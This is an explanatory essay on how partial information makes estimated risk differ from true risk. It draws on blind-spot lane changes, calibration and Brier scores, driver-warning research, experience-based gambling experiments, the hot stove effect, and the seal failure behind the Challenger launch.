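# Estimated risk and true risk when a decision-maker sees only part of the situation

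## Estimated risk, true risk and how the gap between them is measured

A motorcyclist who is about to change lanes and has not seen the car behind will judge the manoeuvre safer than it is, even if the rider reasons correctly from everything in view. Doctors, judges, engineers and the software that advises them also assess hazards from partial information, and what is missing can make their estimates too low or, less obviously, too high. The problem occurs in laboratory gambles, a shuttle launch, driverless cars, bail hearings, a mid-air collision, a missile warning, the testing of language models and the mathematics of supervision.

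*Estimated risk* is the probability of harm that a decision-maker assigns based on their observations and assumptions, multiplied by the severity of the harm when severity varies. *True risk* is the standard that the estimate is compared with. The *gap* is estimated risk minus true risk, so it is negative when someone underestimates the risk and positive when they overestimate it. A *hidden state* is a fact that affects the risk but that the decision-maker cannot see at the time, such as the car behind the motorcycle.

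### What "true risk" can mean

In an invented example, a car is in a rider's blind spot in 1 of every 10 lane changes. Changing lane causes a collision 30 per cent of the time when a car is there and never when the blind spot is empty. In one of these lane changes, a car is there but brakes in time. How risky is that lane change?

Measured by long-run frequency, the risk was 3 per cent, because 3 in 100 lane changes end in a collision. Someone watching from a bridge could see the car and would have put the risk at 30 per cent, which is the probability given fuller information. Judged by the outcome, the risk was zero, because nobody crashed. (An event that could have caused harm but did not is a *near miss*.) All three answers are legitimate, so the claim that the rider underestimated the risk is incomplete until someone specifies which is meant.

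In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) asks what "the risk" that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months could be. The usual method is to take the death rate among people who match Sam in age, sex, smoking and so on. But the rate depends on which characteristics are matched, and there is no single correct set. This is the *reference class problem*. Adding more characteristics does not obviously help, because the matching group shrinks until it contains only Sam, who either dies within the year or doesn't. Even for a coin toss, enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air might push the probability of heads to 0 or 1, quantum effects aside. Dawid suspects that nobody who talks about individual risk really has that much detail in mind, but he finds little evidence that the probabilities stabilise at some less detailed level.

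Real medical risk figures also depend on how people are grouped. Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87 per cent. Dawid traces the number to a genetics company's website, which gave risks of up to 87 per cent by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Grouping people differently would have produced a different figure. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) makes the same point about lung cancer, where the risk is the share of people "like you" who get the disease and someone has to decide who counts as "like you".

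Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, extends this to every probability, including those that look like properties of objects. On his account, a probability is the output of a *prediction method*, in which someone chooses which features of a situation to describe and applies a rule that turns the description into a number. Even roulette odds are produced this way. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon took a device into casinos that predicted the wheel's outcomes better than the equal odds everyone else used.

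We can still talk about true risk if we state the standard used to judge it. The outcome is a poor standard for a single case, since a perfectly informed estimate of 3 per cent will look overcautious 97 times in 100 because the event usually does not happen. Over many cases, outcomes are the only standard that needs no further assumptions.

### Wrong each time, right on average

A rider who knows both rates in the example but cannot see into the blind spot estimates the risk at 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 per cent. Compared with what the watcher on the bridge knows, this estimate is wrong on every lane change. Nine times in ten the risk is 0 and the gap is +3 points; one time in ten the risk is 30 per cent and the gap is −27 points. The gaps average to zero (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 27 = 0).

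A complacent rider assumes there is no car out of sight and estimates the risk as 0. This estimate is exactly right nine times in ten, while the estimate of a rider who knows the rates is never exactly right. The tenth time, the complacent rider's estimate is 30 points too low, so on average it is 3 points too low. The bias comes from the assumption rather than from being unable to see the car, because the rider who knows the rates cannot see it either and has no such bias.

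The general result is the law of total probability:

$$P(\text{harm}) = E\big[\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{observation})\,\big]$$

The average of the risk estimates over all the observations a person might make, weighted by how often each occurs, equals the overall risk. This is because $P(o) \times P(\text{harm} \mid o)$ is the probability of seeing $o$ and coming to harm, and summing these over all $o$ gives the probability of harm.

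Suppose a rider who glances over the shoulder sees a car 80 per cent of the time when one is there, and never mistakenly sees one when the lane is empty. If a car is there in 10 of 100 lane changes, the rider sees it 8 times, and the risk of going ahead is then 30 per cent. The other 92 times the rider sees nothing, but a car is there in 2 of them, so the risk is (2/92) × 30 per cent, or about 0.65 per cent. The glance separates dangerous lane changes from nearly safe ones, but the average risk is still 0.08 × 30 + 0.92 × 0.65, or 3 per cent. If the rider instead assumes the lane is empty whenever no car is visible, the estimates are 30 per cent and 0, and their average drops to 2.4 per cent.

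All this depends on the prior and the model being correct. The prior is the *base rate*, or how often a car is in the blind spot before anyone looks, and the model is everything that links what the rider sees to what happens. This condition is easy to overlook because the equation holds inside any consistent set of beliefs, true or false. Dawid shows that a person's current probability must equal their expectation of the probability that a better-informed expert would give, if the expert started from the same beliefs. The complacent rider also meets this requirement, because someone certain that the lane is empty expects the watcher on the bridge to agree.

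To draw conclusions about real events, and not just beliefs, Dawid requires forecasts to match actual frequencies, both overall and in every subset that can be picked out using the forecaster's own information. If two forecasters meet this requirement and one has more information, then across all the days on which the less informed forecaster gives a forecast of 40 per cent, the better informed one's forecasts will vary but average 40 per cent.

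### Four sources of error

When the average estimate is wrong, or individual estimates are further off than the hidden state alone would explain, the cause is usually one of four things. Having too few observations only scatters the estimates around the right value. Selected observations, a wrong prior or model, and an observed party that behaves differently when watched all shift the average, and collecting more of the same data does not correct this.

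Suppose riders don't know the collision rates and estimate the risk from their own records of 20 lane changes each, made without looking. Their estimates will average 3 per cent, which is the true risk. But the chance of 20 lane changes without a collision is 0.97 to the power 20, or 54 per cent, so more than half the riders will have had no collisions and, if they take their records at face value, will estimate the risk at 0. The rest will have had at least one collision and will put the risk at 5 per cent or more, so no rider's estimate will be correct. Even when the errors are only scatter, a typical small sample underestimates the risk of a rare harm, and a minority of overestimates brings the average up to the true value.

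*Selected observations* are those where a case's outcome, or something related to the outcome, affects whether the case is recorded. Suppose 30 of 1,000 lane changes end in a collision, a true rate of 3 per cent, and half of those collisions leave the rider unable to ride again. A survey that reaches only people who still ride will record 985 lane changes and 15 collisions, a rate of 1.5 per cent. A survey ten times larger would give a more precise estimate of the same wrong rate. Selection can also make the rate too high. An insurer's file that keeps every collision but only one in ten of the uneventful lane changes would show a rate of 24 per cent. A special case is *selective labels*, where the decision-maker's own past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. For example, a rider who never changes lane with a car in the mirror has no record of how often doing so would have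 caused a collision.

A wrong prior is a simple error. A rider who believes that cars sit in the blind spot once in 50 lane changes will estimate the risk at 0.6 per cent, and one who believes it is three times in 10 will estimate it at 9 per cent. Wrong models are more varied. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a driver who is thinking of moving into the lane of a truck, which may be hiding another vehicle that is cutting in ahead of it. Overall, the chance that a vehicle is cutting in is 15 per cent. The truck brakes in only 10 per cent of cases, but when it does, the chance rises to 60 per cent. A driver who sees the truck brake, treats the braking as an opening and still uses the 15 per cent figure will change lane.

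Xu scores a safe lane change as a loss of −1, a dangerous one as +1 and staying in lane as 0. The driver estimates the expected loss of changing lanes as 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.7, but the true expected loss is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. Averaged over all occasions, the driver who looks has an expected loss 0.02 higher than one who never looks and always stays in lane. Xu proves that observing never has negative value when combined with predicting what the observation implies about the unseen, but observing without predicting can have negative value, as it does here.

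In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured how large errors from the choice of model can get when the modellers are competent, using ovarian cancer as the example. They trained 59,400 models under 594 sets of defensible choices (which algorithm, how to define tumour size, which of three hospitals the data came from), with 100 random training samples for each set, and had every model assess the same 100 patients. When only the sample varied, the range that held 95 per cent of the estimates for a patient was on average 22 percentage points wide with 400 training patients and 4 points wide with 10,000. When the choices varied as well, the average range with 10,000 training patients was 39 points, and for one patient it was 99. At a threshold of 10 per cent for surgery, an average of 11 per cent of the models trained on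 10,000 patients disagreed with the majority about a given patient, compared with 12 per cent of those trained on 400.

The models' deviations look like scatter when all the models are compared. But a hospital uses only one model, and for a given patient that model's deviation is a fixed error that more data from the same source will not remove.

The last source of error can occur only when the observed party can tell it is being observed. Suppose drivers give more room to a motorcycle when an examiner is riding behind it, so that only 10 per cent of occupied lane changes end in a collision instead of 30. The examiner's records, though complete and accurate, will show a risk of 1 per cent, a third of the risk on an ordinary ride, because the examiner measured the probability of harm *when watched*. People usually behave better under observation, so the estimate is usually too low, but it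 can also be too high.

### Measures of the gap

Nobody can check a probability against a single event. Checking a set of them is possible, and the basic test is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of events given 10 per cent, about one in ten should happen. Höltgen states it for any finite set of events. If $p_i$ is the prediction for event $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 when the event occurs and 0 when it does not, then the predictions are calibrated on the set when

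$$\sum_i p_i = \sum_i y_i$$

Dividing the number of predicted events by the number observed gives the same comparison as a ratio. The ratio is 1 when predictions are calibrated, below 1 when someone has underestimated the hazard, and above 1 when they have overestimated it.

The *Brier score* works on each prediction separately. It is the average of $(p_i - y_i)^2$, and lower is better. An estimate of 3 per cent scores 0.03² = 0.0009 if nothing happens and 0.97² = 0.9409 if there is a collision. Here are six riders on the same 1,000 lane changes, with a car in the blind spot 100 times and 30 collisions:

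| Rider | Estimates | Collisions predicted | Predicted ÷ observed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the unseen as absent | always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0300 |
| Knows the two rates | always 3% | 30 | 1.0 | 0.0291 |
| Doubles the rate to be safe | always 6% | 60 | 2.0 | 0.0300 |
| Glances, takes an empty view for an empty lane | 30% or 0 | 24 | 0.8 | 0.0228 |
| Glances, allows for missed cars | 30% or 0.65% | 30 | 1.0 | 0.0228 |
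| Sees the whole lane | 30% or 0 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.0210 |

Three of these riders have a perfect ratio, yet one of the three gives the same estimate whether or not a car is alongside. Overall calibration is therefore a weak test. Dawid imagines a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent is calibrated there, and so is one who predicts every day correctly. He proposes checking calibration within subsets, especially those defined by the information the forecaster had. For a rider who can see the whole lane and still says 3 per cent every time, one such subset is the 100 lane changes with a car present, where the rider predicts 3 collisions and 30 occur. A forecaster who could not have known about the car cannot be faulted on that subset. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) concludes that, unless prediction is perfect, everyone belongs to some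 groups in which a risk score is calibrated and to others in which it is not.

The set should also be split by severity. A forecaster who predicts 9 scrapes and 1 death, when 5 of each occur, has a ratio of 1 because both totals are 10, even though five times as many people died as predicted. Höltgen proves that expected utilities add up to the total utility actually received if the predictions are calibrated on each group of events that matter equally, so predictions of scrapes and deaths need to be checked separately.

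The Brier score does reward the riders who look. What makes it trustworthy is that nobody can improve their expected score by reporting a number other than the real frequency. If the frequency is $r$ and the estimate is $p$, the expected score is

$$r(1-p)^2 + (1-r)p^2 = r(1-r) + (p-r)^2$$

and the second term vanishes only at $p = r$. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*. The formula also exposes a weakness where rare harms are concerned. Seeing no risk at all costs the complacent rider only (0 − 0.03)² = 0.0009 over the rider who knows the rates, and the rider who doubles the rate pays precisely the same, although only one of the two is likely to get hurt. In the pair who glance, taking an empty view for an empty lane shifts the score by 0.00004. The ratio of predicted to observed events picks up that error at once. It is worth having both.

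A decision-maker cannot work out either number from its own beliefs alone. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) distinguish a model's expected loss under its own beliefs from its expected loss under the true distribution. They call these subjective and objective risk, using "risk" to mean expected loss. The complacent rider's expected Brier score is 0, a perfect score, under the rider's own beliefs, but 0.03 under the true distribution. Following earlier work, Alamri and colleagues conclude that a model's own uncertainty is no guide to whether to trust the model without some check against the world.

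Checks against the world are noisy when harm is rare. A correct forecast of 3 collisions in 100 lane changes will meet one or none about a fifth of the time. And if there have been no collisions at all, the ratio has a zero underneath and is useless. The *rule of three* covers that case: after $n$ independent trials with no failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. To derive it, suppose each trial fails with probability $p$. The chance of $n$ clean trials is $(1-p)^n$. The bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run of that length would have only a 5 per cent chance:

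$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. So 1,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent. A rider with 100 lane changes and no failures has only just enough evidence to doubt the 3 per cent in the example. The derivation assumes that the trials are independent, that the rate stays constant, and that any failure would have been counted. If the record was selected in a way that could leave out failures, the last assumption fails and the bound is invalid, however large $n$ is.

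### One lane change, computed twice

All these measures need a stated probability, but people on the road do not state probabilities, so researchers mostly ask for ratings. Huang, Yang and Hu (2025), in *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk*, played 113 driving clips to 20 licensed drivers, left out the views that fall in a driver's blind spots, and recorded a running score from 1 (no risk) to 5 (high risk). He, Happee and Wang (2023), in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles*, model ratings from 0 to 10, and point out that in a partly automated car, drivers who feel too much risk intervene needlessly and those who feel too little fail to intervene when they have to. Ratings can show that perceived risk rises and falls, and what it varies with, but they cannot show how far it is from the true risk, because one cannot subtract a collision probability from a rating.

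In *Considering Human Factors in Risk Maps for Robust and Foresighted Driver Warning*, Puphal, Hirano and colleagues (2023) at Honda's research companies avoided the problem by computing both estimated and true risk. They used a planning program called Risk Maps, which predicts a range of possible positions for each vehicle at each speed the rider might choose. The program computes collision risk from how much these ranges overlap and how severe a crash would be, then picks the speed that best balances risk, progress and comfort.

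The researchers ran this program on the world as the rider perceives it, with one of three mistakes built in. They removed a vehicle the rider hadn't noticed, replaced another vehicle's real speed with a misjudged one, or replaced the path it will really take with a wrongly predicted one. The program then plans what a sensible rider with that mistake would do. The researchers also computed the risk of the same plan with the correct inputs, and the system warns when this second figure crosses a threshold. The true risk here is the probability that the same model calculates from fuller information. If the model is wrong about how vehicles move, both figures are affected, and comparing them will not expose the error.

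In the main scene, a motorcycle is behind a slow car while another car comes up in the neighbouring lane. When the rider has not noticed that car, the perceived map shows no danger, the rider plans to carry on, and the simulation ends in a collision. The new system warned at 3.3 seconds, while a baseline system that ignores the rider and assumes everyone keeps a constant speed warned at 5 seconds. When the rider wrongly expected the other car to change lane too, the new system warned around 3 seconds earlier than the baseline. In two scenes at intersections, it warned 2.9 seconds earlier when a driver mistook a fast car for a slow one, and 3.6 seconds earlier when a motorcyclist overlooked a car behind another car.

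In the remaining case, the rider thinks the approaching car is faster than it is. Estimated risk is too high, so the gap is positive, and the rider is afraid to move over and waits for the car to pass. That plan is safe, but once the car has passed, the rider swings out abruptly behind it. Both systems warned at about 12 seconds, so accounting for the rider's mistake did not produce an earlier warning. The overestimate had not made waiting dangerous, and the danger came from the later sudden move, which neither system predicted.

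The early warnings are weaker evidence for the new system than their lead time suggests. The new system's threshold was ten times lower than the baseline's (10⁻⁴ against 10⁻³), and a rising signal crosses a low threshold sooner. Puphal and colleagues have a fair reason for the difference: when the rider makes no mistake, the new system's signal stays lower, so it can use a lower threshold without false alarms. But they set both thresholds on only four scenes with at most three vehicles each, so part of the gain may come from the choice of thresholds. They also gave the system correct, noise-free information about the rider's mistake, and no people rode or drove in the tests. A camera that misreads the rider would shorten the lead. The simulations also did not test whether a real rider would show *deference*, letting the warning settle the decision, or *override* it and change lane anyway.

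Later work has dealt with some of this. In *Reducing Warning Errors in Driver Support with Personalized Risk Maps*, Puphal, Hirano and colleagues (2024) adjusted warnings to a risk factor inferred from each driver's behaviour, and showed examples with fewer false alarms and fewer missed warnings. In *Human-Based Risk Model for Improved Driver Support in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, Puphal, Flade and colleagues (2024) combined this risk factor with the three mistakes and ran more than 200 simulations of six scenarios, including overtaking and a pedestrian stepping out. Where the driver had made a mistake, warnings came on average 1.55 seconds earlier than the baseline's for a "defensive" driver and 1.07 seconds earlier for a "normal" one. For a "confident" driver, they came on average 0.24 seconds later, and 7.75 seconds later in the worst run.

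The middle figure, for the normal driver, best isolates the effect of knowing about the mistake, because the normal driver shares the baseline's settings. The defensive driver's system multiplies the warning signal by ten and the confident driver's divides it by ten, so their results also reflect a change in sensitivity. The confident driver's warnings were delayed, but false alarms disappeared in 28 per cent of the variations. In sudden events, such as the one with the pedestrian, no driver could gain much warning time. In every misjudged-speed run the driver took the other vehicle to be 4 metres per second slower than it was, so the runs did not test the awkward case in which the driver overestimates the speed.

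The system was still given the drivers' mistakes. Inferring them from sensor data is a separate research field, and *TransGaze-Object* (2026) attempts one part of it with a program that takes an image of the driver's face and a list of the objects in the traffic scene, and predicts which object the driver is looking at. This could help detect a car the driver hasn't noticed. But a driver can look straight at a car and still misjudge its speed, and gaze alone would not reveal that mistake.

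## Laboratory choices from small samples of experience

In a laboratory gamble the experimenter sets the odds, so the true risk, meaning the long-run frequency of the bad outcome, is known. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested two ways of learning the same odds with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half the students read the odds on a computer screen. The other half saw two buttons, and each click drew one outcome at random from the gamble behind that button. These students could click as often as they liked, at no cost, until they were ready to choose one gamble and play it for money.

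One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points, or a 10 per cent chance of losing 32 points and otherwise no loss. The gamble costs 3.2 points on average, so it is slightly the worse option. Of the students who read the odds, 36 per cent took it. Of those who learned by clicking, 72 per cent did. There were six problems, and 25 students from each group faced each one:

| Option A | Option B | Chose A after reading the odds | Chose A after clicking |
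|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

Hertwig and colleagues count an outcome as rare if its probability is 20 per cent or less. In every row, a larger share of the students who clicked than of the other group chose the option that looks better if one ignores the rare outcome. The average difference between the groups was 36 percentage points, and only the difference in the second row was small enough to be plausibly due to chance.

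Psychologists call this difference the *description-experience gap*. It is a difference between two groups' choices, not between estimated and true risk, so it does not show which group's choices better reflected the true risk. The students who read the odds may also have been biased. According to prospect theory, the account of risky choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people who are told the odds choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are.

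### Seven draws and a one-in-twenty harm

The students who clicked stopped after a median of 15 draws, about seven per button. Suppose that 1,000 people each try an option seven times, and that each try has a 5 per cent chance of causing harm. On average, 70 per cent of them (0.95 to the power 7) would experience no harm. Another 26 per cent would experience harm once, an observed rate of 1 in 7, or 14 per cent. The remaining 4 per cent would experience it at least twice, a rate of 29 per cent or more.

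If they all take their own records at face value, their estimates average 5 per cent but, as with the riders' records of 20 lane changes, nobody's estimate is correct. Seven people in ten are 5 points too low, and everyone else is at least 9 points too high. To have a 95 per cent chance of meeting the harm even once, a person would need 59 tries. (This is the rule of three read backwards, since 3 divided by 0.05 is 60.)

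Larger samples reduce the skew only slowly. Hertwig and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 people each make 20 draws, with a 10 per cent chance of the event on each draw, 392 will see it fewer than two times, 285 exactly twice and 323 more than twice. In their experiment, 78 per cent of the students who clicked saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied.

The outcomes students saw while clicking affected their choices. In the problem with the 32-point loss, 12 of the 25 students who clicked had seen the loss less often than expected, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the other 13, 6 took it (46 per cent), much closer to the 36 per cent among students who read the odds. The groups are tiny, but the pattern is what one would expect if the draws explained most of the difference between students who clicked and those who read the odds.

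People may stop early, even though clicking is free, because they can hold only about seven outcomes in short-term memory. Small samples may also make the choice look easy. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, found that the average payoffs people had drawn from two options typically differed by about 40 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for options with stated odds. Someone who has drawn only a few outcomes is therefore likely to think one option is clearly better and stop. However, in one experiment they review, payments ten times higher raised the typical sample from 11 draws to 33.

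### How much of the difference is sampling error?

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, objected that Hertwig and colleagues had mistaken a statistical effect for a psychological one. Their best example is the last row of the table. If 100 people draw eight times from each button, about 82 will see only zeros from the button that can pay 32, and about 73 of them will also see at least one win from the other button. Given what those 73 people saw, choosing the other button is sensible, and it doesn't show that they gave a small probability too little weight.

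Fox and Hadar separated three things that could go wrong. The rare outcome may turn up too seldom in the sample, the person may misjudge how often it turned up, or the person may know the rate and still give it too little weight when choosing. Only the last would contradict prospect theory. Fox and Hadar obtained the original data and applied the theory, with its published parameters, to the rates each student had seen. The theory fitted most choices, about as well as it fitted those of students who had read the odds. They concluded that sampling error caused almost all of the effect.

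On that view, the description-experience gap should disappear once both groups have the same information. Several laboratories tried to arrange this. Some raised the payments or required around 100 draws. Others had people draw without replacement, so that their samples matched the odds exactly, or took what one person had drawn and described it to someone else. Wulff and colleagues collected the results and found that a gap remained, ranging from 3.5 to 26.1 percentage points, with a weighted average of 14.8.

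Some of these methods make the results hard to interpret. If someone never drew the 32, the description made from their sample offers a choice between 0 for certain and 3 for certain. Everybody takes the 3, so the two groups agree simply because one option is plainly better. Requiring a fixed number of draws also removes the decision about when to stop, which may be part of how people normally judge.

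The meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues offers a way to address this problem. They assembled 80 data sets in which 4,400 people made 45,239 choices after drawing samples, along with 31,353 choices that 2,208 people made from stated odds. They then selected 3,681 trials in which the rates a person had seen were within a tenth of the true probabilities (9 to 11 per cent for a 10 per cent event, say). The two groups still chose differently in these trials, so sampling error does not fully explain the difference. The difference also appeared in five of the six problems that had enough matching trials to examine separately.

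Across all the studies in which people decided when to stop drawing, the description-experience gap is smaller than the original experiment suggested. It is 9.7 percentage points when measured by how often people choose the option that the rare outcome favours, and 13.4 when measured by how often they choose as prospect theory predicts. The gap is about 20 points when people choose between a gamble and a sure thing, but only about 7.5 when they choose between two gambles, possibly because both options contain rare outcomes whose effects partly cancel. People drew a median of 20 times in total, and in 36 per cent of trials at least one possible outcome never appeared.

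Wulff and colleagues rank sampling error as the largest cause of the difference, but their own figures leave some room for doubt. The studies that equalised information seem mostly to have paired a gamble with a sure thing. The difference for such pairs is normally about 20 points, and in these studies it still averaged 14.8. If missed outcomes explained most of the difference, one would expect less to remain, though this is only a rough guide because the studies being compared used different problems.

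It is unclear what causes the rest of the difference. In the original experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75 per cent of final choices and the first half only 59 per cent, which suggests that people rely on an even smaller sample than the one they drew. But the meta-analysis found this recency effect only when people chose for themselves when to stop, so it cannot explain a difference that persists when the experimenter fixes the number of draws. *Sample decisions with description and experience* (Klingebiel and Zhu, 2023) offers a newer idea, which separates how people receive information from what information they receive. Someone who reads that an outcome has a 10 per cent chance knows its probability, while someone who has drawn it once in ten tries knows only its frequency in that sample, and so has less reason to be confident about which option is better.

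### What people choose and what they say

None of these choices measures estimated risk directly. In the problem with the 32-point loss, the gamble is better on average for anyone who puts the chance of losing below 3 in 32, or 9.4 per cent. A student who thinks the loss is impossible and one who puts its chance at 9 per cent therefore have the same reason to gamble. More than a third of the students who had read that the risk was 10 per cent still took the gamble, presumably because they were willing to accept a known risk.

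Fox and Hadar repeated the experiment with 46 students at Ben Gurion University, and also asked them to recall the possible outcomes and estimate the probability of each. The typical student's estimates correlated at 0.97 with the rates that the student had seen, and were off by 6 percentage points on average. That error is small on a scale from 0 to 100, but it is larger than a 5 per cent risk itself. For the low-probability gambles alone, the correlation was 0.84.

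People report fairly well what has happened to them, and they underestimate a rare harm mainly because they have experienced it too rarely. This limits what anyone can learn about the risk by asking them. A person who has tried something seven times without harm will sincerely say that it looks safe, even if they have counted the outcomes correctly.

Researchers agree much less about how people weigh a rare outcome once they have seen it. When Fox and Hadar applied prospect theory to the probabilities that students stated, it predicted 63 per cent of choices, compared with 40 per cent when they used the true odds. A coin toss would predict 50 per cent. Among the analyses that Wulff and colleagues review, 12 report that people who learn from experience give rare outcomes too little weight and 14 report that they give them too much. One study, by Jarvstad and colleagues, is in both groups because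 it shows too little weight relative to the frequencies people experienced and too much relative to the probabilities they judged.

### The hot stove effect

Participants in these experiments could draw without paying, and a bad draw did them no harm. Outside the laboratory, people usually learn about an option by living with the result, and after a bad result they may stop choosing it. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* retells Mark Twain's observation that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot stove again, but will not jump on a cold one either. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called this the *hot stove effect* and used it to explain why people and organisations look risk averse and resistant to change, without assuming that they have those traits.

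The effect comes from an asymmetry in which errors get corrected. People who think an option is safer than it is go on using it, and their experience catches up with them. People who think it is more dangerous than it is avoid it, and so never collect the evidence that would change their minds. (Selective labels in bail cases arise in a similar way.)

Suppose the same 1,000 people have each tried an option seven times, with a 5 per cent chance of harm each time, and the 302 who were harmed then give it up. Their estimates stay at an average of about 16.6 per cent. The other 698 carry on until they have made 100 tries each, and their average estimate rises from 0 to 4.65 per cent. The average estimate over all 1,000 people was exactly 5 per cent before anyone quit, and is now just over 8 per cent. It rose because further experience corrected only the low estimates, even though everyone counted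 correctly.

A stricter rule, closer to the cat's, makes the bias worse. Suppose everyone keeps using the option until the first harm and then never touches it again. Someone who quits at try $n$ has a record of $1/n$, and with a true risk of $p$ the average of those records is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n}\,p(1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{p}{1-p}\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

For $p$ = 5 per cent this comes to 15.8 per cent, about three times the true risk. The estimate is too high for everyone who quits before the 20th try, which is 62 per cent of people. Averaging people's estimates leaves this bias in place, but it can be removed by pooling their records. Each person has one harm and made 20 tries on average, so dividing total harms by total tries gives 5 per cent.

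*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that sampling less after a bad start can lead people to underestimate payoffs, even if they don't quit altogether. In its example, the payoffs average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. A learner draws twice, then draws ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. A first average of +1 shrinks to about +0.17 on average, because ten new draws dilute it, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67. Across all learners, the mean final average is −0.141, and 58.7 per cent end up with an average below zero.

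The bias reverses when someone samples more after a bad start, as an investigator might. The extra draws dilute bad early results but not good ones, so the person's estimate is too favourable on average. Both biases shrink as the total number of draws grows.

Denrell considered learners who start from a correct prior and update it by Bayes' rule, so they give a record of three draws less weight than a record of twelve. Their beliefs are right on average, as the law of total expectation requires (it extends the law of total probability to quantities such as payoffs). But if payoffs and the prior are both normally distributed and a better first impression leads to more draws, most of these learners end up with estimates below the prior mean. So when most people in a group rate an option as worse than it is, that does not prove that any of them reasoned badly or ignored the size of their sample.

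Denrell's research summary, *Hot Stove Effect*, cites evidence from outside gambling experiments. People underestimate how trustworthy others are, which fits the theory because someone who never trusts strangers doesn't find out that they would have behaved well. Dittmar and Duchin (2016) found that executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less. This is consistent with a hot stove effect, but the experience may instead have changed how much these executives disliked losses, or taught them something true about debt.

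Small samples hide rare harms, while the hot stove effect preserves people's impressions of harms they have experienced, so the two biases often act in opposite directions. Which is stronger depends partly on whether people still see an option's results after they stop choosing it. If they do, avoiding the option no longer cuts off evidence about it, but if they see only the results of their own choices, both biases operate. Barron and Erev tested the second case in 2003 with the first problem in the table (an 80 per cent chance of 4, or 3 for certain), and every click counted for money. According to Hertwig and colleagues, people chose the gamble 63 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent after free clicking and 36 per cent after reading the odds. The intermediate figure is consistent with disappointing clicks driving some people away from the gamble for good, but it also includes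 early choices, when nobody yet knew what the buttons paid, so it can't separate the two biases.

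## The Challenger launch: a risk judged from the flights with damage

People in the gambling experiments misjudged risks mostly because they had seen too few outcomes. In January 1986, the managers of the space shuttle had 24 flights to learn from, and they misjudged a hazard partly because they looked at only some of those flights. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January, on the programme's 25th flight, after a seal in one of its two booster rockets leaked. All seven people aboard died. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in such cold weather.

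Nobody put a number on the risk that evening. Here, the true risk of the launch means the probability that someone could have calculated from the complete flight record. For the programme as a whole, it means the fraction of flights that ended in a loss.

### What the seals did, and why cold mattered

Technicians assembled each booster at the launch site from four steel segments packed with solid fuel. This left three *field joints* per booster, or six per shuttle. At each joint, the rim of one segment slotted into a groove in the next. Two rubber O-rings, each about 0.28 inches (7 mm) thick, ran around the joint to keep the burning gas in. The second ring was meant as a backup. A layer of putty protected both from the heat.

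The rings needed pressure to seal. At ignition, the gas pushed the putty outwards, the putty squeezed the air ahead of it, and the air forced the first ring into the gap between the metal parts. But the same pressure bent the joint, widening the gap by up to 0.029 inches (0.7 mm) within about 0.6 seconds. The squeezed ring had to spring back fast enough to keep the gap closed. If it was too slow, hot gas could get past it (*blow-by*) or burn into it (*erosion*).

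Cold rubber springs back slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared sealing a joint with it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes tests showing that the effect also depended on how tightly the metal squeezed the ring. With a starting gap of 0.004 inches, the rings failed to seal at 25°F (−4°C), were marginal at 40 to 50°F, and sealed consistently without blow-by only at 55°F (13°C). With a gap of 0.020 inches, they mostly sealed even at 25°F.

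The average gap in the joint that failed was probably 0.004 inches. Nobody could have known how tight the joint was on launch day, because the segments changed shape after assembly as the fuel inside them settled. The cold was dangerous mainly in combination with a tight joint.

### The teleconference of 27 January

Accounts of the launch often mix up several temperatures. The forecast Thiokol received the afternoon before was for a low of 22°F, with air at about 26°F (−3°C) by the planned launch time of 9:38 a.m. Many later analyses use 31°F, which was NASA's lower limit for the air temperature at launch and is also the joint temperature listed for *Challenger* in the Rogers Commission's table of flights. The 53°F (12°C) that the engineers talked about was the calculated temperature of the rings on the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985. *Challenger* lifted off two hours late, in air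 at 36°F, and the Commission estimated that the coldest part of the failed joint was 28°F, give or take 5 degrees.

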